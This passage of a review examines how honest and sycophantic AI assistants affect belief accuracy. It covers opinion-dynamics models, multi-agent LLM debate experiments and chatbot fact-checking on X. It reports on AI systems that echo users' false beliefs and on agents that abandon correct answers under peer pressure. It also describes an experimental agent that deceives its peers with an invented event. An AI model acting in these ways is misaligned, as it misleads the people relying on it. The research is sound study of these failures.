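The calculation so far assumes that mistaken people consult honest assistants as often as everyone else. If the man with the antibiotics stops using the assistant that contradicted him, and all other mistaken people do the same, honest answers reach only people who are already right. The term *λh*(1 − *x*) drops to zero and the correction stops. After that, the share of people who are right changes only by chance. The probability that the population eventually agrees on the truth equals the share who held it when the correction stopped. But in a well-mixed population, the time needed to reach agreement grows in proportion to the number of people, so a large society would stay divided more or less indefinitely.

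Avoidance does much more harm when some sources always give the false answer. If these sources supply 5% of the answers and people who hold the truth don't avoid them, the number of people who are right halves about every 69 reconsiderations until almost nobody is right.

Partial avoidance does less damage than one might expect, because people can get the truth secondhand. Suppose there are no fixed falsehoods and one person in ten keeps using honest assistants whatever they say, while the others avoid these assistants whenever their own beliefs are wrong. That tenth of the population learns the truth, and the rest copy it from them. Everyone still ends up right, but it takes about ten times as long.

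This route fails if he also stops listening to her. Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, model opinions as numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone averages the opinions close enough to their own, and a few truth seekers also give some weight to the truth. Hegselmann and Krause prove that, under certain conditions, a single truth seeker can lead everyone to the truth. But as *Free Information Flow Benefits Truth Seeking* (2017) explains, when only some people seek the truth, they may lead only some of those around them to it and leave the others permanently wrong.

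When people ignore distant opinions, a source that moves gradually may correct more of them than one that states the whole truth at once. Suppose the truth is 0.9, two people both start at 0.3, and each ignores opinions more than 0.2 away from their own. Only the first seeks the truth. If she gives it a weight of one half, she moves to 0.6, and the second person stops listening to her and stays at 0.3 forever. If she gives it a weight of one tenth, she moves to 0.36, he keeps listening to her, and both eventually reach 0.9. He keeps listening as long as her weight on the truth is no more than one third.

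*Opinion dynamics of social learning with a conflicting source* compares two versions of this model and finds that when access to the truth is more restricted, raising the proportion of truth seekers does little to bring the society to the truth.

### Assistants that remember past opinions

An echoing assistant repeats what the user believes now, so a user who has just learned the truth from a friend will hear it from the assistant too. An assistant with a long memory might instead repeat what the user used to believe. De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano (2020) studied such a source in *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information*. They had social media feeds in mind, but their rule also fits an assistant that adapts to a user's history.

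With probability *λ*, a person copies a personal source, and otherwise a random other person. The source keeps a running count, *n*, of how many more times the person has held opinion A than opinion B. It recommends A with probability

*cⁿ* / (1 + *cⁿ*)

where *c* is slightly more than 1, and the excess, *δ* = *c* − 1, is the strength of reinforcement. At first the source recommends each opinion equally often. With a reinforcement of 0.01, it recommends A 73% of the time once the person has held A 100 more times than B, and more than 99% of the time once the difference is 500.

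Whether people come to agree depends on a race. Chance moves the population as a whole towards one opinion, while each person's own history pulls their source towards A or B. In a small group, the population moves first, all the personal sources line up behind the same opinion, and everyone agrees. In a large group, random differences between people average out, so the population stays near an even split while individual histories diverge. People then settle into two lasting camps. For *λ* below one half and weak reinforcement, De Marzo and colleagues show that a group still reaches consensus if its size is below

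((1 − *λ*)² / *λ*²) × (*δ*/2) × (1 + *λ*/*δ*)^(1/*λ*)

This is a lower bound, so somewhat larger groups may also agree. When reinforcement is very strong, meaning the source almost always repeats the opinion the person has held most often, the limit itself is estimated to be (1 − *λ*)²/*λ*⁶.

| Probability of consulting the personal source (*λ*) | Group size that still reaches consensus, reinforcement 0.01 | Estimated limit, very strong reinforcement |
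|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | At least 10.5 billion | 810,000 |
| 0.2 | At least 330,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.3 | At least 2,500 | 670 |
| 0.4 | At least 120 | 88 |

At a reinforcement of 0.01, people who consult their personal source one time in ten could agree even if the group included everyone on Earth. If they consult it four times in ten, the formula guarantees agreement only in a group the size of a small school. *Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model* (Iannelli, De Marzo and Castellano, 2022) extended the model to more than two opinions and found that the amount of personalised information needed to prevent consensus shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

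In this model, a group that reaches consensus is as likely to agree on the falsehood as on the truth, because the two opinions are interchangeable and everyone starts with one at random. A society split into two camps still includes some people who are right.

Adding honest assistants to this model shows how much harm memory does. Suppose that people have long histories, that a share *u* of them have mostly believed the truth, and that every answer that isn't honest repeats the user's usual opinion. A person with a false history will change it only if they hear the truth more than half the time, from people and assistants together. This requires an honest share above

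(½ − (1 − *λ*)*u*) / (1 − (1 − *λ*)*u*)

If 20% of people have a history of believing the truth and everyone consults an assistant three times in ten, the share of honest assistants has to exceed 42%. With only 5%, about 24% of people believe the truth at any one time, barely more than the original 20%. Honest answers persuade people, but their other assistants soon return them to their old view. If half the population has a history of believing the truth, the required share falls to 23%, and if more than 71% does, no honest assistants are needed. Sycophantic assistants that remember users' past views can therefore completely stop a small honest minority from spreading the truth, while those that echo only current views just slow it down.

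### Teachers in well-connected positions

An honest minority might do better if it reached the people others listen to. In *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti extend their single-user model, described earlier, to a social network. Ordinary people consult a sycophantic assistant and also move towards their contacts' beliefs. A few well-connected "teachers" start with the same false belief, but move towards the truth at a constant speed and ignore everyone else.

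Let *m* be the average belief of ordinary people, measured as the log-odds of the falsehood, so that positive values are wrong and negative values are right. It changes at the rate

d*m*/d*t* = *s*(*m*) + *Jkω*(*T*₀ − *vt* − *m*)

The first term, *s*(*m*), combines the assistant's echo, the person's own scepticism and any outside evidence. The second term is the pull of the teachers, who start at *T*₀ and move at speed *v*. This pull depends on how strongly people conform to each contact (*J*), their average number of contacts (*k*) and the share of links that lead to a teacher (*ω*).

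At first, the population rests at a false belief, where the assistants' echoing balances people's scepticism. As the teachers move away from that belief, they pull harder on the population, and its resting point shifts towards the truth. At the tipping time, the population can no longer rest on the false side, and all of it moves to the truth. If the teachers start out undecided, doubling their speed halves the tipping time.

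As in the naming game, a minority has more influence when its members are well connected. In many networks, the share of people with *k* contacts falls roughly as *k* to the power −*γ*, where *γ* is the degree exponent. When *γ* is 2.5, the best-connected 5% of people have about 7.4 times as many contacts as the average person, so they account for 37% of all link ends. The same number of teachers chosen at random would account for 5%. If only half of the targeted people agree to become teachers, the organisers have to approach the top 10% to recruit the same number, and the teachers' share of link ends falls to 23%.

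A worked example shows how much this helps. Suppose the echo is strong enough that people without teachers are about 90% sure of the falsehood, each has six contacts on average, and conformity is 0.1 per contact. With the best-connected 5% as teachers, the population tips once the teachers are 94% sure of the truth. With a random 5%, the teachers would have to reach odds of about three trillion to one. (The example sets the strength of the echo to 2 and both of the model's rates of spontaneous opinion change to 0.5, with no outside evidence.)

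No honest source should be that certain about anything disputed. In the equations, the teachers' log-odds grow without limit, so even a tiny group of teachers eventually has enough influence. If the teachers' confidence stops at 99%, the example has a critical mass again. Teachers then need about 26% of the links, which takes 26% of the population if they are chosen at random but only about 1.7% if they are the best-connected people.

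Ghosh and colleagues also compare a few fast teachers with many slow ones under a fixed budget, defined as the teachers' share of links multiplied by their speed. A few fast teachers work better if the teachers begin more convinced of the falsehood than the average person is at the tipping point, because slow teachers would pull people the wrong way for a long time. Otherwise, many slow teachers work better. In the example above, the dividing line is between 76% and 79% confidence in the falsehood. In their conclusion, they recommend a few fast teachers without repeating this condition. People who already use honest assistants would probably start well below that line, so by the same mathematics it would be better to reach more of them.

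The simulations support the formula for the tipping time in several kinds of network, but not in one where a person's contacts mostly know one another, as friends often do. The first simulation also doesn't show tipping in the strict sense, because at its settings the echo is too weak to create a separate false resting point. The population follows the teachers, who lean towards the truth from the start.

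The most doubtful assumption is that the teachers always reach the truth. The equations would work equally well if the teachers moved towards a falsehood. Hubs, or highly connected people, are also a risk when they have no special knowledge. In Braha and de Aguiar's simulations, majorities were less accurate in networks with a few hubs, because so many others copied them.

The model also assumes that people listen to the teachers and are pulled more strongly the further a teacher's view is from their own. Hegselmann and Krause assume the opposite, that people ignore views too far from their own. If so, people would stop listening to fast teachers. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports a more encouraging experiment with real people, which compared human-only networks with networks in which each person also had a personalised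 AI bot that argued for the accurate view of political statements. Participants often followed the bot, moved towards the truth and sought out other people who agreed with it. But every participant in the treatment group had an accurate bot, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few people with honest assistants could have corrected the rest.

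## AI agents that discuss and correct one another's answers

Developers sometimes have several AI agents discuss a question before the user sees an answer. If most of the agents tend to defer, one or two honest ones might still keep the group accurate. Evidence could give an honest minority an advantage because these questions have correct answers, whereas the naming games among language models described earlier did not.

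In a typical discussion, each agent first answers alone. The agents then read one another's answers, usually with the reasons for them, and decide whether to revise their own. After one or more rounds, the system takes a majority vote or has a separate agent judge the answers.

Suppose the man with the cold puts his question to a system of five agents, four of which support whatever the user proposes. Without discussion, they would vote four to one for antibiotics. To change the result, the honest agent must persuade at least two of the others before the vote. If it has a 25% chance of persuading each one independently, it will succeed 26% of the time. To succeed half the time, it would need about a 39% chance with each. A judge could choose the honest agent's answer without a majority, but only if it recognised that the answer was better.

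### Mixing deferential and independent agents

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) varied how deferential the agents were. Two or three agents, running on Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B, discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds. Each agent received one of eight instructions, ranging from putting accuracy and honesty before agreement (the "troublemaker") to pleasing the other agents even if that meant being less accurate (the "peacemaker"). Despite its name, the troublemaker was told to be honest, not to disagree for the sake of it. No user stated an opinion, so the agents could defer only to one another.

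Groups generally did worst when all their agents were highly deferential. The best groups were less deferential overall but often included both deferential and less deferential agents, perhaps because an agent that never defers can't learn from a better answer. The table shows results for pairs of agents on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions.

| Pair | Worst mixture | No instruction | Best mixture | Best single agent |
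|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen agents | 82.0% | 83.6% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 79.0% | 81.0% | 82.1% | 85.5% |

The mixture made little difference, and even the best pairs were less accurate than a single Qwen agent. The researchers picked the best mixture from at least 45 combinations, so part of its small advantage is probably luck. Larger groups did better on MMLU Pro, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning. Two Qwen agents and one Llama scored 73.0% without special instructions, compared with 66.5% for Qwen alone.

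Yao and colleagues also examined questions on which the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right. They counted a discussion as a failure unless every agent ended with the right answer. Of the discussions between two Llama agents on CommonsenseQA, 86% failed, compared with 27% of those among two Qwen agents and one Llama on MMLU Pro. These rates overstate how often agents abandoned correct answers, because they include discussions in which the agents never agreed. Agents that abandoned correct answers more often also got higher sycophancy scores from a grading model (correlation 0.90), although the two measures overlap. The agents deferred more as the rounds went on, and the researchers recommend stopping after two or three.

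Adding a judge raised the accuracy of the Qwen and Llama pair on CommonsenseQA from 81.0% to 86.5%. Two agents that disagree can't outvote each other, so a judge is especially useful to a pair. Telling the judge to be more or less deferential made little difference.

### Whether one dissenter frees the others

A lone honest agent could also make it easier for others to stand by what they already know. The psychologist Solomon Asch found this effect in people, in experiments published in 1951. Each participant had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after several accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the accomplices about 32% of the time. When one accomplice gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

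*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open models ranging in size from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered questions alone, then answered the ones it had got right again after seeing the answers of seven supposed participants. When all seven gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time. When one of the seven gave the correct answer instead, the models still adopted the wrong one 14.1% of the time, which is not a significant change.

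The average conceals a difference between large and small models. The next table shows how often they switched to the wrong answer.

| Correct answers among the seven | Up to 4 billion parameters | 7 to 14 billion | 27 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Large models benefited a little from the first ally and more from each additional one. Smaller models adopted the wrong answer about as often with one or two allies as with none, and the rate fell sharply only when the two sides were nearly equal in number. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the rate at which they conformed to a unanimous majority, to 6.7%, but one ally still made no significant difference on average.

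Other experiments also have mixed results. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports that Llama 3 70B conformed 69.9% of the time when six other agents gave the same wrong answer and 32.6% when only three did, but suggests that a single dissenter may increase conformity. Soffer and colleagues cite one study in which a few correct answers reduced conformity on visual tasks, and another in which a single correct ally increased it in most models. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked leading models the same question many times, with and without a made-up consensus, and found that the consensus shifted even these newer models' answers.

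People and models seem to respond differently to a dissenter even when the dissenter supports their own answer. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) cites a 1969 study by Allen and Levine, who found that a partner who gave the participant's own answer reduced conformity on every type of question, while a dissenter with a more extreme view did so only on some. People therefore seem to benefit from support for their own judgement as well as from a break in unanimity. The ally in Soffer and colleagues' experiment also gave the answer that the model had reached alone, but had little effect.

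The experiment doesn't show what an honest agent could achieve by arguing, because the seven participants gave only a letter, without reasons. It also started from questions the model had answered correctly, so it tested whether an ally helps the model keep a correct answer, not whether a dissenter can correct a wrong one. That protection is still useful in a sycophantic group, because a deferential agent often answers correctly when nobody has suggested a different answer.

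### Telling agents which of their peers are sycophantic

An honest minority should have more influence if the other agents can identify which answers to discount. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, tested this with groups of six models, two Llama and four Qwen, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. A user asserted a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Each model gave a verdict on whether the user was correct, then received the others' verdicts and could change its own over several more rounds.

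The researchers measured the models' sycophancy beforehand on 250 other questions. They asked each question neutrally, then asked again after the user had endorsed a wrong answer. One of their scores is how often the model switched to the user's answer when its neutral answer had been different. A model that switched on 50 of 200 such questions would score 25%. The researchers turned the scores into labels, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", and showed each model the labels of its five peers.

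The labels raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points. On 15 new subjects, the same scores raised it by about 14 points. As the discussion went on, the models' accuracy rose and then levelled off with labels, but fell without them.

The labels gave the models no new facts about the questions, so the improvement must have come from how the models treated the user's claim and one another's verdicts. In the terms used earlier, the labels raised the trust ratio *r*, the weight of an honest answer relative to a sycophantic one, without adding any honest agents. The scores behind the labels, like the earlier test in which a user states opposite beliefs, require no answer key, so developers can use them on questions whose answers nobody has checked.

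However, the user in this experiment was always wrong, so anything that made the models more suspicious of the user would have raised their accuracy. The explanation of the labels mentioned past cases in which agents had validated "the user's incorrect stance". Labels assigned at random also tended to reduce sycophancy, though generally by less than the real ones, so some of the gain probably came from the warning itself. The benefit could be smaller in a test where the user was sometimes right.

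The labels also seem to have worked more by reducing the influence of bad advisers than by increasing that of the best one. When a model changed its verdict, the researchers recorded which of its peers had already held the new one. By this measure, the average influence of Llama 8B, one of the more sycophantic models after an unlabelled discussion, fell from about 20% to 15%. The influence of Qwen 32B, which almost never gave in to the user when tested alone, stayed at about 20%.

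### When the influential agent is lying

Relying on a single source is dangerous if that source is dishonest. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) adapted 120 stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Five agents each knew about only some of the moves, but together they had enough evidence to work out where the object ended up. In one version of each discussion, all five were honest. In the other, one of the two agents that knew about the last move tried to mislead the rest, for example by inventing a later move that put the object back where it had been.

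The researchers ran both versions with groups of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.5 agents. When all the agents were honest, at least three of the other four agents chose the true location in 72.5% of runs. With one deceptive agent, that fell to 14.2%. In about half of the failures, a majority chose the false location, and in the rest the agents didn't agree on any location. Grok 4.5 did best when all the agents were honest and worst when one was deceptive, so skill at combining evidence did not protect against false evidence.

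Most of the harm came from the deceptive agent's false statement, which honest agents went on repeating. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the deceptive agent gave its account and then left. The remaining four agents found the true location in 37 of 120 runs, compared with 31 when it stayed for the whole discussion. When it left without saying anything, they succeeded in 93, so they had enough evidence to find the location without it.

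The other witness to the last move always told the truth, but the three agents who had not seen that move endorsed the false account in 70.7% of their statements and the true one in only 25.4%. This is less irrational than it sounds, because the lie was compatible with much of what the honest agents knew and they had no way to check the rest. An agent who saw the object reach its true location, for example, could not necessarily rule out a later move.

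Adding three observers with no evidence of their own made the group more cautious but no better at finding the truth. Majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but majorities for the true one also became rarer. Similarly, Chandra and colleagues' informed users learned to distrust a sycophantic chatbot but couldn't get the truth from it.

### When some agents are honestly mistaken

An agent can also mislead a group unintentionally, for example after reading a false web page. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a misleading passage to none, one, two or all three of the agents in a discussion. They compared each discussion with a simple majority vote among three independent answers, where the same number of answers came from a model that had read the passage. This separates the effect of the discussion from the effect of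 having several answers.

With one misinformed agent, discussion was never significantly better than a simple vote. On moral questions it was worse, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the discussion ended in a vote, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded agents who would otherwise have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, discussion was often better, by up to 24 points.

Discussion therefore gives minorities more influence than a vote does, whether they are right or wrong. That helps a lone honest agent among misinformed ones, but it can't explain the whole improvement, because discussion also helped when all three agents had read the false passage. The agents may have noticed problems with the passage once they had to defend its conclusion.

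On WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test of common sense, correct information spread further than false information. Correctly informing one of three agents produced 48% to 81% of the gain from informing all three, while misinforming one did only 25% to 28% of the damage of misinforming all three. The advantage was smaller on factual questions and disappeared there for one of the three models. In groups of five, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started out wrong had the right answer by their last turn, so accurate majorities won mainly by outvoting them.

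False answers also spread for reasons unrelated to how convincing they were. When agents disagreed with a peer, they were no more likely to adopt its answer if that peer was the misinformed agent. But the misinformed agent disagreed with its peers more often, and its answer spread in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, compared with 0% to 17% when it spoke first. A developer who knew which agent was honest could give it the same advantage by letting it speak last.

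### What decides whether truth has an advantage

An honest minority can have more or less influence than a dishonest one. Truth did better on WinoGrande than in the stories about moved objects, most likely because the agents could check claims only in the first case. An agent can reread a common-sense question to check whether a suggested answer fits, but it can't go back and watch an object move. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two experiments used different models and only one included deliberate deception. If the explanation is right, an honest agent could help the man with the antibiotics a lot, since the other agents probably already have the information that viruses cause most colds and may need only a reminder.

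An agent's influence also depends on its position in the network. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let networks of up to about 100 agents form their own connections while they answered questions together. Both true and invented claims spread further when they came from central agents than when they came from agents at the edges. Over five rounds, correct answers became more common when the central agents were reliable and less common when they were not.

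Stronger models usually became more central, which should favour the truth, but an agent's role could matter more than its ability. Agents told to explain answers became more prominent than agents told to verify them, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model. So if a few honest agents are assigned to check the rest, few others may listen to them. Reducing the weight of messages from explainers to verifiers made the network modestly more truthful when the explainers were the less reliable group, but a similar change made the results worse when the prominent agents were the reliable ones.

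Labels can also reduce an honest agent's influence. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, the wrong majority sometimes belonged to the model's own group, such as the same model family or an arbitrary "Group Blue". A correct ally from the other group then made the model more likely to follow the majority (21.4%, compared with 16.7% without the ally). The effect was larger for safety credentials: when the model and the wrong majority both had a credential and the correct ally lacked one, conformity rose from 23.5% to 35.8%. Kasprova and colleagues' labels helped because they reflected measured behaviour, but when labels are false or irrelevant, one agent's correct answer can make another more likely to choose the wrong one. Reasoning before answering removed most of the effect of group membership, but the researchers didn't test whether it also removed the effect of credentials.

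### Recognising a minority that is right

When agents disagree, the minority usually doesn't have the better answer, but a system could overrule the majority in the cases where the minority does. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three agents from different developers debated 1,754 questions. They ended up split two to one on 686, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those, or about a quarter. Always siding with the lone agent would therefore probably have lowered accuracy. Majority voting got 74.3% of all the questions right, while a perfect judge of when to overrule it would have reached 84.3%.

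When He and colleagues used another language model as the judge, it did worse than simply keeping the majority's answer, which they suggest was because it had the same weaknesses as the debaters. A small statistical classifier did better. It used features of the debate, including whether the lone agent held its position and introduced new arguments, and whether the agents in the majority merely endorsed one another. When the classifier overruled the majority, it was right 81.2% of the time. That figure may be too high, because the researchers tuned the threshold for overruling the majority separately on each set of questions. The classifier also relied partly on GPT-4o's ratings of the agents' reasoning.

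Simpler measures have had mixed results. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that promising agents a reward for correct answers didn't significantly reduce how often they abandoned correct answers, and in many cases increased it. A one-sentence warning that the extra passage might be unreliable worked better. In tests by Becker and colleagues, it raised accuracy by up to 18 points in groups that had all read a false passage and then voted, and it didn't measurably lower accuracy when the passage was true.

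*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) found that the agents' reasoning ability and the group's diversity mattered most to whether debates about logic puzzles succeeded. Changing the order of discussion or showing agents one another's confidence helped little, and pressure from the majority discouraged agents from correcting mistakes independently. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* finds that measures that help models resist wrong peers also make them less receptive to right ones, so making every agent more stubborn is not a good solution either. If a developer trained the four agreeable agents in the antibiotics example to ignore social pressure, they might stop deferring to one another, but the honest agent would also find it harder to change their minds.

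## Fact-checking tools and warning labels

An honest AI system can also publicly correct claims that thousands of people are reading. On the social network X, users can ask a chatbot to check a post, and the answer appears in the same conversation. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025. Most people just ask whether the post is true, which gives a sycophantic system little to agree with. These tools may therefore be the closest thing to an honest minority already in wide use.

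### How a request and a Community Note work

Suppose a post claims that antibiotics shorten colds. A reader who doubts it can reply and tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, or a similar bot from the AI search company Perplexity. The bot posts its answer beneath the question without anyone having to approve it or vote on it first. Other users can argue with the answer in the thread.

Community Notes, X's volunteer fact-checking programme, has more steps. A contributor writes a short note about a post and marks the post as potentially misleading or not misleading. Other contributors rate the note. X shows it beneath the post only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. In simplified form, the scoring model explains each rating as

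rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

Only the note's helpfulness counts towards display. If one political camp likes a note and the other rejects it, the model attributes the ratings to political leaning and the note stays hidden. About 90% of notes never appear, according to the news site Indicator.

| | Reply from Grok or Perplexity | Community Note |
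|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Any user who tags the bot | Enrolled volunteers and, since September 2025, AI writers |
| Who approves it | Nobody | Contributors with differing views |
| Who sees it | Mostly the person who asked | Everyone who sees the post |
| Typical wait after a request | About a minute | Several hours, if a note appears at all |
| Possible verdicts | True, false or mixed | Misleading |

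Grok and X's Community Notes rarely cover the same posts. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first three months on X, in spring 2025. The exchanges involved 69,157 different posts, and contributors wrote notes on 4.9% of them. Among posts where users had asked Grok to verify something, 10% had notes written on them, but only 2.2% had a note that X displayed. Posts that drew more requests to Grok were no more likely to get a displayed note, after adjustment for factors such as popularity and topic, so contributors don't seem to be responding to Grok.

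Wack and Warren (2026) found in *Fact-check?* that in early 2026 Grok typically answered within a minute, while the typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Someone had already called Grok on 86% of the posts that eventually got a displayed note. Until the note appeared, Grok's answer was often the only check available.

### How often the answers are right

Renault and colleagues compared the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. A later version of the paper, which Wack and Warren cite, expanded the sample to 188 posts. In that version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%).

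Agreement with fact-checkers understates accuracy when the fact-checkers also make mistakes. The later version used three ratings (true, false and uncertain). If all errors are independent and split evenly between the two wrong ratings, its agreement rates imply that a fact-checker is right about 75% of the time and Grok about 73%. That puts the reliability of an answer, *q*, roughly midway between the 60% and 90% used in the earlier calculations. The estimate would be too high if Grok and the fact-checkers tend to make the same mistakes.

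The version of Grok on X also did worse than the versions the researchers accessed through xAI's developer interface. Those versions agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts they both checked, and flatly contradicted each other on 13.6%. Readers can't easily tell which to believe, because only 30% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren studied named a source or gave a link.

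Errors are especially likely when the facts are new. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found inaccurate and conflicting answers in about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots about false claims before and after it published its own articles on those claims. After publication, Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to recognise fake images of the Earth that they had previously got wrong, but two other Gemini models still got them wrong. The chatbots' accuracy therefore depends partly on the work of human fact-checkers.

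Well-documented falsehoods are easier for chatbots to reject. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with the ratings company NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign states and did better than search engines.

### Wrong without flattery

Questions about voting rules, such as registration deadlines, make a useful test because the person asking usually has no opinion to flatter. Shortly before the US midterm elections, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported results for seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resembled what voters type.

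In an October sample, 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). One in three of Claude's answers, one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's were wrong or out of date. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit that ran the test said it got comparable results on the web.

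The result for Claude is striking because Anthropic's audits, described at the start, had found falling sycophancy in its recent models. But training a model to be less sycophantic doesn't teach it facts such as Michigan's voter registration deadline. A calibrated assistant could still have limited the damage by admitting that it was unsure and sending the voter to the election office. The published figures don't include how confidently the chatbots made their errors, so we can't tell how often they admitted uncertainty.

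A separate test by ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, had similar results. Its report *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of answers to general election questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and that 12% could have misled a voter. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late.

### Whether chatbots are displacing the volunteers

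Grok's arrival on X coincided with a fall in the number of Community Notes. Indicator reports that Zhou and Hou projected the trend from the three months before Grok's launch and compared it with the three months after. Requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below the trend. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial fall in proposed notes and suggest that people may use chatbots instead, though they don't claim to have shown that Grok caused the fall. Three months is a short period for projecting a trend, and Community Notes may have been losing contributors anyway.

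The number of notes has since recovered. Wack and Warren counted about 1,046,000 notes in 2024 and 810,000 in 2025, a drop of 23%. Contributors then wrote 877,000 in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. AI writers, which X has allowed since September 2025, may account for part of the recovery. Their share of the notes that contributors rated helpful rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January.

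More AI-written notes would make the two systems less independent, since similar models could make the same mistake in both. Ratings from people with differing views still provide a check, but only for readers who wait for them. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, people shared a screenshot of one AI-written note, which contained a false claim, before contributors had finished rating it.

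### Why confirming true claims matters

People can be wrong by doubting something true as well as by believing something false. Wack and Warren studied which of these mistakes fact-checking systems address. They took a 10% sample of posts from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok to check the facts or asked whether something was true or correct. They then used a Claude model to classify Grok's answers. Grok gave a true-or-false verdict on 19,042 of the questioned posts and rated 51.4% of them true.

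Grok's calling about half the posts true is also modest evidence against sycophancy, because people mostly ask about posts they doubt, and a chatbot that echoed their doubts would have called most of the posts false. Some users were mocking the post rather than asking about it, but leaving them out only raised the share of "true" answers to 53.2%. A chatbot that answered at random would also say "true" about half the time, so Wack and Warren had Perplexity's model check a sample. Where it could reach a verdict, it confirmed 84% of Grok's "true" answers and 80% of its "false" ones. The two models may share errors, but Grok's answers were clearly not random.

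Community Notes can't reassure readers that a questioned post is accurate, because X's rules allow it to display only notes that call a post misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes defending questioned posts, and X displayed none of them, although raters marked these notes "helpful" more often than notes calling a post misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). Professional fact-checkers could publish confirmations but seldom do. Across 39 organisations, only 8% of verdicts were "true". The exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions and rated nearly three quarters of the claims it checked "true".

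The absence of a note provides almost no evidence that a post is true. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. By Grok's verdicts, a questioned post with no note therefore has a 52.8% chance of being true, compared with 51.4% for all questioned posts. A displayed note is much more informative, since Grok judged about 81% of the posts with notes to be false.

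A source that only contradicts people can also teach them to doubt true claims along with false ones. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which fact-checks and media-literacy training reduced belief in false information but also made true information seem less credible. Like the "wet blanket" assistants described earlier, such a source reduces belief in falsehoods without increasing belief in the truth.

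### Corrections from the other side's chatbot

Even an accurate answer doesn't help if people dismiss it as partisan. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans than by Democrats.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's politics affect how people respond to its corrections. The study used two versions of GPT-5.1 with web search. One was instructed to express left-leaning principles and could search only left-leaning outlets, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Both were also supposed to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. The researchers told participants which kinds of outlet each chatbot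 used but not that it had a political slant, though most participants noticed the slant.

In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them true, on a five-point scale. They then discussed four of the headlines with each chatbot and rated them again. In the second experiment, 293 people each chose one of the chatbots and used it for all eight headlines. The table shows the average change in trust.

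| Headline and verdict | Assigned to both chatbots | Chose one chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True, chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

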